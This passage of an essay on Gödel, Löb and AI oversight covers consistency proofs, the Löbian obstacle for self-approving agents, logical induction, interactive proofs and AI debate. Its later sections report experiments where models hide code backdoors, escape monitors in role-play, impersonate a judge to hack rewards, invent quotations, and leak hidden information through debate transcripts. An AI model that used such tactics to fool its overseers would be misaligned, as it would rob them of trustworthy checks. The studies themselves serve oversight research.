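PA proves that for every x, the selector's output is a PA-proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Deriving Con(PA) from this would require a step from "for every x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" to "no x codes a proof of 0 = 1", and that step is not valid in PA. Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) shows that the second theorem excludes a selector whose outputs all use axioms from one finite part of PA, because PA would then prove Con(PA). The theorem does not exclude Artemov's selector, because longer derivations can require ever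 more axioms.

Richard Kimberly Heck, a philosopher at Brown University, objected that the formal statement is too easy to prove. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) considers the claim that, for any theory T containing Q and every n, T proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including this one. If T is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and T can verify this by a finite check. The claim therefore holds for every such T, even PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom, and a weak fragment of PA can prove it. Artemov replied that he had criticised this notion of consistency himself and had proposed a different one. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of consistency in the same sense.

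In his later *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov accepts that the formal statement is not enough. He describes a "pathological" selector that checks whether n codes a proof of a contradiction and, if so, uses that contradiction to prove that n doesn't. PA verifies this selector too. He therefore also requires an informal mathematical argument that a selector gives a genuine reason in each case, and uses the formal proof only to confirm that the argument needs no axioms beyond PA's. He notes that the usual reading of the second theorem also relies on informal judgement, since we have to reject Rosser-style sentences as expressions of consistency.

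That comparison is fair, but it moves the persuasive part of the proof outside the formal system. The informal argument convinces us because we accept PA's axioms as true, so it would not convince someone who doubts them. Artemov himself wrote in 2024 that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

His case against Con(PA) is also weaker than it looks. He objects that "every number" in PA covers more than 0, 1, 2 and so on, because some structures that satisfy PA's axioms also contain infinitely large elements. But the same objection applies to every general law in PA, including x + y = y + x, and nobody concludes that this law isn't about ordinary numbers. Read in the ordinary way, Con(PA) means only that PA has no proof of 0 = 1.

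A more modest reading is easier to defend. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the construction to ZF and distinguishes three grades of proof. The lowest is a program that produces a proof of each statement, perhaps by exploiting a contradiction. The middle grade is a program that finds the axioms a given derivation uses and proves them consistent. The highest is a proof of the single sentence Con(T), which is the only grade the second theorem excludes.

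Selectors do not let a weak theory prove the consistency of a much stronger one. Gadsby shows that T can prove the consistency of a theory W by a selector exactly when T proves "if Con(T), then Con(W)", so selectors have the same limits as relative consistency proofs. PA can prove the consistency of some slightly stronger theories this way, such as PA plus a weakened version of Con(PA), but not that of PA plus Con(PA) itself.

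### Löb's theorem

A layer may not need to certify a whole theory. It might be enough for the auditor to accept that if the board has proved a particular payment proper, then the payment is proper. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines this kind of trust: one theory trusts another about a sentence A if the first proves "if the second theory proves A, then A".

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory T can prove its own reliability about a statement A, in the form "if T proves A, then A", only if T already proves A. We can derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

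1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves A, then A". Add the negation of A to T and call the result T*.
2. T* proves that A is false, and so it proves that T does not prove A.
3. If T* were inconsistent, then T would prove A. T* can prove this fact about itself, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency.
4. By the second theorem, T* is inconsistent. Therefore T proves A.

Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives the second incompleteness theorem, since "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(T).

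The result also applies to stronger theories. Suppose that S contains T, and that T proves "if S proves A, then A". S proves whatever T proves, so T also proves "if T proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, T proves A. A weaker theory can therefore prove that a stronger one is reliable about a sentence, in this sense, only if it can prove that sentence itself.

Both limits concern proofs that nobody has produced yet, and the situation changes when somebody presents a particular proof. For any particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of A in T, then A". If n does code such a proof, T proves A. If it doesn't, T can verify that by a finite check. The conditional follows either way. Gödel noticed this in 1938, but the remark wasn't published until 1995. A bookkeeper who cannot prove that their future reasoning will be right can still accept each piece of it after checking it. If the proof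 comes from a stronger theory, the bookkeeper can check every step but has to take the extra axioms on faith.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to machines that build other machines. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor much like itself, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the simplest design, an agent acts only when it has a proof that the action serves its goal.

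Suppose such an agent, using theory T, considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent cannot list everything the successor will do, particularly if the successor is cleverer, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this guarantee only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if T can prove the guarantee for that theory.

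Three hypothetical payment programs, A, B and C, share the goal of never letting the charity's balance fall below £10,000. We assume that the bank's behaviour is fully computable, so the goal is a Π1 sentence about all future days. Each program takes a step only after proving that the goal will still be met. C reasons in PA, B in PA₁ (PA plus Con(PA)), and A in PA₂ (PA₁ plus Con(PA₁)).

- **A considers B.** Suppose PA₁ proved some step safe, but the balance would fall too low on day 900. PA₁ could establish that by calculating the first 900 days, so it would be inconsistent. A has Con(PA₁) as an axiom, which excludes this. A therefore proves that every step B takes is safe, and switches B on.
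- **B considers C.** The same reasoning works with Con(PA), which is an axiom of B's theory. B switches C on.
- **C considers a copy of itself.** C would need Con(PA), which PA does not prove, so the reasoning stops here. By Mostowski's result, C can still approve a successor that uses only some finite part of PA.

Each handover uses up one consistency axiom. A designer who wants a hundred handovers before the chain reaches PA can start with a hundred such axioms, but any finite number will eventually run out. A weaker theory need not make C a worse program, since C may run faster and find proofs that A would never reach in practice, but it does limit what C could prove with unlimited time. If C had to approve A's future decisions in advance, it would need to prove the consistency of a theory stronger than its own, which the derivation at the start of this section rules out.

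There are ways to avoid the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless series of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and no agent's theory falls below a set strength. It also considers letting the second agent think but not act, which replaces the problem of giving general permission to delegate with a more tractable one. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

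Artemov suggests that his result removes a logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, but it leaves another in place. An agent needs a general way to pass from "T proves A" to "A" before it can rely on proofs it has not seen, and Grobner notes that a selector does not provide one.

### Probability instead of proof

The obstacle applies to agents that act only on proof. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz explored a less demanding standard in 2013. They assign each sentence A a probability P(A), which follows the usual laws of probability and equals 1 for every theorem. The language includes a symbol for P, so some sentences are about the values of P. Their reflection principle is that if P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

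A version of the liar paradox shows how this works. Let L be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "P(L) is less than ½". If P(L) were less than ½, P would assign probability 1 to that statement and therefore to L, which is a contradiction. If P(L) were more than ½, P would assign probability 1 to "P(L) is more than ½" and therefore 0 to L, which is also a contradiction. So P(L) must be exactly ½. The principle does not apply to the statement "P(L) is less than ½" at that value, and P assigns the statement probability ½. P can thus describe its own values to any degree of precision, but not exactly.

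Christiano and his colleagues proved that such a P exists, which gets much closer to self-knowledge than Tarski's theorem allows for truth. But no program can calculate P. If one could, we could use P's values to compute a consistent theory that settles every arithmetical sentence, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out. The principle concerns the probabilities P assigns to statements about its own values, and does not by itself determine which successors an agent should build.

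In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a computable way to assign probabilities to logical sentences. A logical inductor changes these probabilities each day, like prices in a betting market, while a slow program lists theorems. No efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This requirement ensures that the probabilities converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability.

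The inductor also develops a kind of self-trust, in that it comes to defer, on average, to the prices it expects to assign once it is better informed. Suppose it repeatedly priced sentences at 0.3 while expecting to price them at 0.6 a month later. A trader could keep making money by buying now and selling later, so the pattern cannot last. Löb's theorem does not forbid this self-trust, because it does not require the inductor to prove anything.

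A logical inductor can become confident about a theory's consistency without proving it. If PA is consistent, an inductor that learns PA's theorems becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction in PA fits within a million symbols, and later that none fits within much larger limits. Its probability for Con(PA) settles strictly between 0 and 1, as does its probability for the consistency of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. A weaker reasoner can therefore estimate how likely a stronger theory is to be consistent and improve that estimate with experience. Mathematicians trust ZFC for a similar reason, since decades of heavy use have produced no known contradiction.

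These guarantees hold in the long run, with no stated limit on how long that is. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a research note whose writer checked its references in April 2026, calls the method computationally impractical at scale and finds no fully satisfactory solution to the obstacle. Another limit is that an inductor's self-trust is about beliefs, whereas the 2013 agents had to decide whether to switch on another agent that would act on the world.

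Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) address that decision directly in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. Demski and his colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probability. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

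Other researchers change the logic or what counts as an argument. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have true knowledge and strong evidence for their beliefs, but do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the resulting logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates quantities from informal arguments and might accept "there is a good argument that X is large" as evidence that X is large. The paper suggests that Löb's theorem would not prevent this, but says that investigating the idea properly requires a clearer picture of how such a program would work.

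## Can a weaker checker find errors in a stronger system?

The inconsistency in Gottlob Frege's logic is a well-known counterexample to premise 4 of the argument, that a layer which cannot certify a theory cannot detect errors in it either. Frege had built a system from which he meant to derive arithmetic by logic alone. In June 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If this class is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Frege's axioms implied that the class exists, so his system was inconsistent. Russell did not need a stronger system to show this. The derivation takes a few lines, and anyone who can see that each line follows from the earlier ones can confirm it.

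The same goes for every inconsistent theory, because Q is enough to confirm the contradiction. A program can also find the contradiction by listing the theory's proofs until it reaches a proof of 0 = 1, but nobody can say in advance how long this will take. Suppose we add to PA an axiom that gives the wrong last digit for the result of a 10¹⁰⁰-step computation. The enlarged theory is inconsistent, but unless the computation has a shortcut, finding the contradiction requires a calculation too long for anyone to finish.

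### Which errors show from below

A weaker checker can also recognize that a claim about every number is false when it is given a counterexample. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime, and the first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the next one, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417. A schoolchild who would never have found the factor 641 can do the multiplication and see that Fermat was wrong.

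Q refutes every false Π1 sentence, so a consistent theory that contains Q never proves one. Anyone who believes that such a theory is consistent can therefore trust all its theorems of the form "every number passes a given computable test". The theory can still prove false sentences of other forms.

One such mistake supports premise 4. Let M be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians assume, then this axiom is false but M is still consistent. So M is stronger than PA and contains a definite error about numbers, which PA cannot refute because that would mean proving Con(PA).

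Testing particular numbers cannot expose the false axiom, which amounts to the claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. For any number we name, both PA and M prove that it does not code such a proof, but no collection of these results contradicts the claim that some larger number does. Similarly, if the charity's board insisted that a letter authorising a payment was somewhere in the archive, the auditor could settle the matter by searching only if the archive were finite.

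PA₁, which is PA plus Con(PA), refutes the axiom in one line. PA₁ is neither stronger nor weaker than M, because each proves a sentence that the other refutes. PA lacks the true assumption Con(PA), but a reasoner can have that assumption without being stronger than M.

Whether a weak theory such as Q or PA can expose an error depends mostly on the logical form of the false claim.

| Error in the stronger theory | Detectable from below? | Why |
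|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | Always | The derivation is finite, and Q can verify each step |
| An invalid step in a written proof | Always | The rules of inference are mechanical |
| A false claim that every number passes a check | Always | One counterexample refutes it |
| A false claim that some number passes a check | Sometimes | Failed searches never settle it, so the weaker theory needs a general proof that no number passes |
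| A false claim that a program stops on every input | Sometimes | The weaker theory has to prove that the program runs forever on some input |

"Always" here means given unlimited time, and "sometimes" includes many easy cases. For instance, PA refutes the claim that some even number has an odd square. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule, although M shows that it holds for some errors.

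### Checking is easier than finding

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, which takes accuracy and patience but no new ideas. Someone looking for a proof has far more to consider, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols. Mathematicians do not search blindly, but no program can calculate, for every sentence, a length within which PA must have a proof if it has one at all. With such a limit, we could decide whether PA proves any given sentence by checking every text up to that length, and no algorithm can decide this.

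Some computations are also easier to check than to carry out. Suppose a powerful computer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product C. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised takes about three million:

1. Choose a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
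3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two answers.

If C is wrong, the answers agree at most half the time, so 20 repetitions with fresh random columns reduce the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million. According to a Georgetown lecture course, the check is significantly faster than the best known algorithms for multiplying the tables. The checker does not have to trust the computer or know how it computed C.

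### Interactive proofs

Freivalds's check uses chance, and a checker that can also ask questions can do still more. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier of a claim. The verifier can make random choices, but its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover, even a dishonest one, may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false claim.

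In the simplest case, the prover sends one written proof, which the verifier can check quickly without asking questions. Letting the verifier ask questions greatly extends what it can check. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which MIT's *The power of interactive proof systems* calls a celebrated result. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs of this kind. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A verifier can thus confirm answers that it almost certainly could not work out in the time it has, although nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems too hard to solve quickly.

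The main method in Shamir's proof is the sum-check protocol, which the course at Georgetown credits to Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. For example, let g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97). The verifier wants to know the sum of g over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover claims it is 11.

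1. The prover adds up g for y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open, and sends the result, 7X + 2. At X = 0 and X = 1 this gives 2 and 9. The verifier confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and sends it to the prover. At X = 5, the first message gives 37, so the prover now has to defend 37.
3. The prover sets x to 5 in g and sends 11 + 15Y. At Y = 0 and Y = 1 this gives 11 and 26, which add up to 37 as they should.
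4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4. At Y = 4 the second message gives 71. The verifier now calculates g(5, 4) = 10 + 60 + 1 = 71 without help, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 12 instead. It cannot send 7X + 2, because that line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so it sends a different line, say 8X + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier happens to choose 0, the false claim goes undetected and the prover can answer honestly from then on. If the verifier chooses 5, the false line gives 42 where the true one gives 37. The prover then has to defend 42 with a second false line, say 11 + 20Y, which agrees with the true one only at Y = 0. If the verifier chooses Y = 4, the false line gives 91, but the verifier calculates 71 and rejects the claim.

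The prover has one chance in 97 of escaping detection in each round, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 per cent. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound as the sum of the polynomial's degrees in its variables divided by the number of possible challenges. Five independent runs would reduce the 2 per cent chance to less than four in a billion.

The verifier must keep each challenge secret until the prover has committed to a message. A prover that knew the challenge would be 5 could support the false claim of 12 with the polynomial 50X + 78. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12 modulo 97, as the claim requires. Its value at 5 is 37, which is the true value, so the prover could answer honestly afterwards.

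With only four cases, the verifier could easily add them up itself. But each new variable doubles the number of cases and adds only one round to the protocol. According to lecture notes from the National University of Singapore, a verifier without a prover would need 2ⁿ evaluations for n variables. For 50 variables, that is more than a thousand trillion. With the protocol, the verifier needs 50 rounds and a single evaluation of g, although it would have to use a prime much larger than 97 to keep the risk of error small.

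This matters for oversight because sums can express claims about every case. Suppose the charity's payment software bases each decision on 50 yes-or-no facts, and the board claims that no combination of them lets a payment through without a second signature. We can turn the software's rules into a polynomial that equals 1 for each combination that breaks the claim and 0 for the rest. The claim is true if the sum over all combinations is 0. If the board has a machine that can act as the prover, an auditor with a laptop can check this sum, using a prime larger than the number of combinations. MIT's *Sumcheck* says the protocol proves a kind of statement that has no known short proof of the ordinary sort.

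The auditor has then certified the rules with a tiny risk of error, although the board's machine is far more powerful. Gödel's theorems do not forbid this, because the number of cases is finite. The protocol needs a question that somebody can write down exactly as a polynomial, which excludes questions like "Is this payment in the charity's interest?"

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this idea for less exact questions in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge who could not have answered the question alone decides which is right. The debate is meant to reduce a large disagreement to one small enough for the judge to settle.

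*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system proposes a large change to some software, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function to defend it. The second replies that a library function does not behave as the trace assumes. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the software runs on a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

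Irving and his colleagues showed that a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that they can break the question into smaller ones, and that the judge is right about the last small question. Their only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits.

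In the 2018 proposal, the honest debater might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but real debaters have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a moderate number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. One debater works through a computation, the other may stop it to dispute any step, and the judge examines only that step. However, the first debater must write out a complete argument, in steps that a human could judge, instead of expanding only the disputed part.

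Without a complete argument, a dishonest debater can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and a debater claims that x is itself prime. It divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, so it knows that one of the ten claims is false. But it cannot show the judge which one, because it would have to narrow down where the factor lies, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers of this size. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also appeared in earlier debate experiments.

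Brown-Cohen and his colleagues' 2025 protocol changes the opponent's job. A prover still breaks the claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator gives each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only a tenth. If it divides that claim's range into ten again, the next estimate will be off by about a hundredth. The prover's reward depends on the size of the errors it points out, so it gains very little from hiding a mistake it cannot find itself.

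The first part of the protocol's guarantee is that an honest prover does well against any estimator if it can answer every subquestion and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would need serious flaws to overturn this majority, so ρ is 4.

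The other part of the guarantee covers dishonest provers and does not need stability. For every dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low using only moderately more computation. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false claim.

An argument is least stable when every step must hold. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. The protocol takes less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so it suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than it suits formal proofs. The guarantee also assumes that training leads the debaters to an equilibrium of the game and that the final human judgements are right. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie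 Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake and joined as authors.

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still be left with a biased impression. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debater that shades its reported probabilities slightly in every round, within the judge's tolerance. It can still win with a true claim, but the transcript also carries information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A cross-examiner that looks for small deviations persisting over many rounds limits this, but it gives the judge more work.

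A person often has only one AI system's answer and no opponent to criticise it. Researchers call this consultancy when the system argues for its answer and responds to the person's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that the person should accept an answer only because it has passed checks, each with a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. A persuasive explanation alone would not be a reason to accept the answer. Such checks are hard to find for questions that are less exact than arithmetic.

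### What weaker judges catch in practice

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how a weaker overseer's chances of success fall as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They measured general ability by the models' Elo scores on a website where people vote on models' answers. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead gives a player odds of ten to one. The table gives the Guard's estimated success rate when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

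| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent.

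In the programming game, stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The Guards were no worse at spotting a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and the models are well behind current ones, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. The games do show that weaker overseers miss a lot. Gödel's theorems give no basis for predicting a rate of 13.5 per cent, or any other rate above zero.

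More recent experiments show more clearly when a critic helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A weaker model judged whether each answer was right, given either the answering model's defence alone or that defence and a critic's arguments. The researchers scored the judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers, with a maximum score of 100.

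The critic helped in three of the five pairings. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent. Yet Flash's score as a judge of Pro's answers rose by 14.0 points with a critic. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 15.7 points as a judge of Opus 4.6. A Qwen model gained 14.0 points on the programming problems, but only 7.3 with simpler instructions. In all three pairings, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

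In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge largely stopped checking for itself. When one judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the cases the researchers reviewed. With a critic, the figure was 16 to 31 per cent, because the judge tended to summarise what the critic said. Further rounds of argument made no difference in any pairing. Elasky and colleagues caution that results from five pairings support a hypothesis but do not establish a law.

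A weak judge may do better if the stronger systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of competing to win. Compared with debate, this method did 6.3 per cent better on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse for two stronger groups of judges. But a judge who sees only an agreed answer has no warning if both models make the same mistake.

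*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people benefited from debate more reliably than weaker models did. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

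These judges started below chance, and their score of 57.6 per cent is not far above it. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, has a p-value of 1.0 and so does not statistically support the claim.

The results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both models were right most of the time before the debate, so they are a poor stand-in for an overseer that lacks the ability to judge the question.

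A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use its verdicts for training, because the stronger model then learns which mistakes the judge makes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, reported that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debaters trained against themselves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker judge remains reliable as training continues. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and never gave them to the judge.

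When the model presented its solutions without a critic, it soon learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and was rewarded more as a critic when the judge rejected them. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Flash Lite, the judge, solved 66.7 per cent of these problems itself, so it helped to train a model stronger than itself.

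This success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default lead to the judge being fooled unless designers restrict the players. They also tested debate with a judge that could not reason at length before its verdict. The critic began to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first player reply partly made up for this.

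All these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could count the judges' mistakes. No one has tested whether debate helps as much with research plans or value judgements, which have no known answers to check against. Even in mathematics, a critic that can identify the correct verdict may be unable to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

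## Does undecidability rule out checking an AI system?

Many recent papers that cite Gödel depend mainly on the halting problem or on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly decide a property of behaviour for every program. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from Gödel and the halting problem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control is unattainable, defining it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. But a system can adhere to a requirement without being predictable. For example, nobody can predict which floors a lift's passengers will choose, yet a simple interlock keeps the lift from moving with its doors open.

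Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most detailed case that undecidability limits the checking of AI systems, in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He concludes that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that adding supervisors does not help.

### One verifier for every system

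Gumbau Mezquita treats a safety property as a set of behaviours that count as safe. A universal verifier would decide, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to that set. He argues that no verifier can simultaneously be infallible, complete (accepting every safe system) and fast enough to use.

If the system can receive infinitely many inputs, Rice's theorem rules out the verifier. Gödel's first theorem implies that any fixed theory strong enough to describe such systems cannot prove every true claim about their safety.

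If the system runs on one particular finite machine, a verifier can search all its possible states, but the search may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita then considers all finite machines at once and applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the logic of "every" and "some" applied to individual objects.

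The proof uses the halting problem. For any program, we can write a sentence describing a completed run as a finite table of the memory's contents at each step. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the program stops, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever. If an algorithm listed every sentence that is true in all finite structures, we could recognise a program that never stops by waiting for its negation to appear. We can already recognise a program that stops by running it, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

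These theorems rule out a method that works for every program or every sentence. They leave open whether somebody can prove that one particular program, such as a charity's payment software, meets a few requirements. The limit on speed also assumes that the verifier works alone. Gumbau Mezquita shows that the hardest cases for a fixed machine are PSPACE problems, and interactive proofs let a weak verifier check those with help from a powerful but untrusted prover.

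### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita next considers a system that modifies its own code. A rewriting rule takes the text of any program and returns the text of the next version. His Theorem 7 has three conditions:

- If two programs behave in the same way, their next versions also behave in the same way.
- A program that never answers any input counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
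- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether one rewriting step preserves its status, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof is short:

1. The next version's behaviour depends only on the present behaviour, so "keeps its status when rewritten" is itself a property of behaviour.
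2. The program that never answers has this property.
3. The safe program with an unsafe next version lacks it.
4. Some programs have the property and others lack it, so Rice's theorem applies.

The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions that do not follow from it. One is that no algorithm can decide whether the next version is safe even when we know that the present one is. His own example contradicts this. To show that the theorem's conditions can hold, he counts a program as safe if it answers every input, and his rule for producing the next version keeps only the answer to input 0. Every safe program then has an unsafe next version, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right whenever the present version is safe. The only difficulty in this example is finding out whether the present version is safe.

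He also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing. He regards such a system as no longer general, so he infers that no system can be both safe and general.

### A program that keeps changing and stays safe

We can test this inference with a counterexample of our own. Call a program safe if it always answers 0 or 1. The rewriting rule takes a program that computes a function g and returns a program that does the following on input n:

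1. Run g on 0 and on n.
2. If the two answers are equal, and are 0 or 1, return 1 − g(0).
3. Otherwise, never answer.

This rule meets all the conditions of Theorem 7. The new behaviour depends only on the old behaviour. A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its next version, which never answers either. Finally, the program that answers 0 to input 0 and 1 to every other input is safe, but its next version answers only input 0, so it is unsafe.

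If the first program answers 0 to everything, the next version answers 1 to everything, the one after that answers 0 to everything, and so on. The behaviour never settles, but a one-line induction proves that every version is safe, because the rule turns constant 0 into constant 1 and constant 1 into constant 0. A computer can check this proof.

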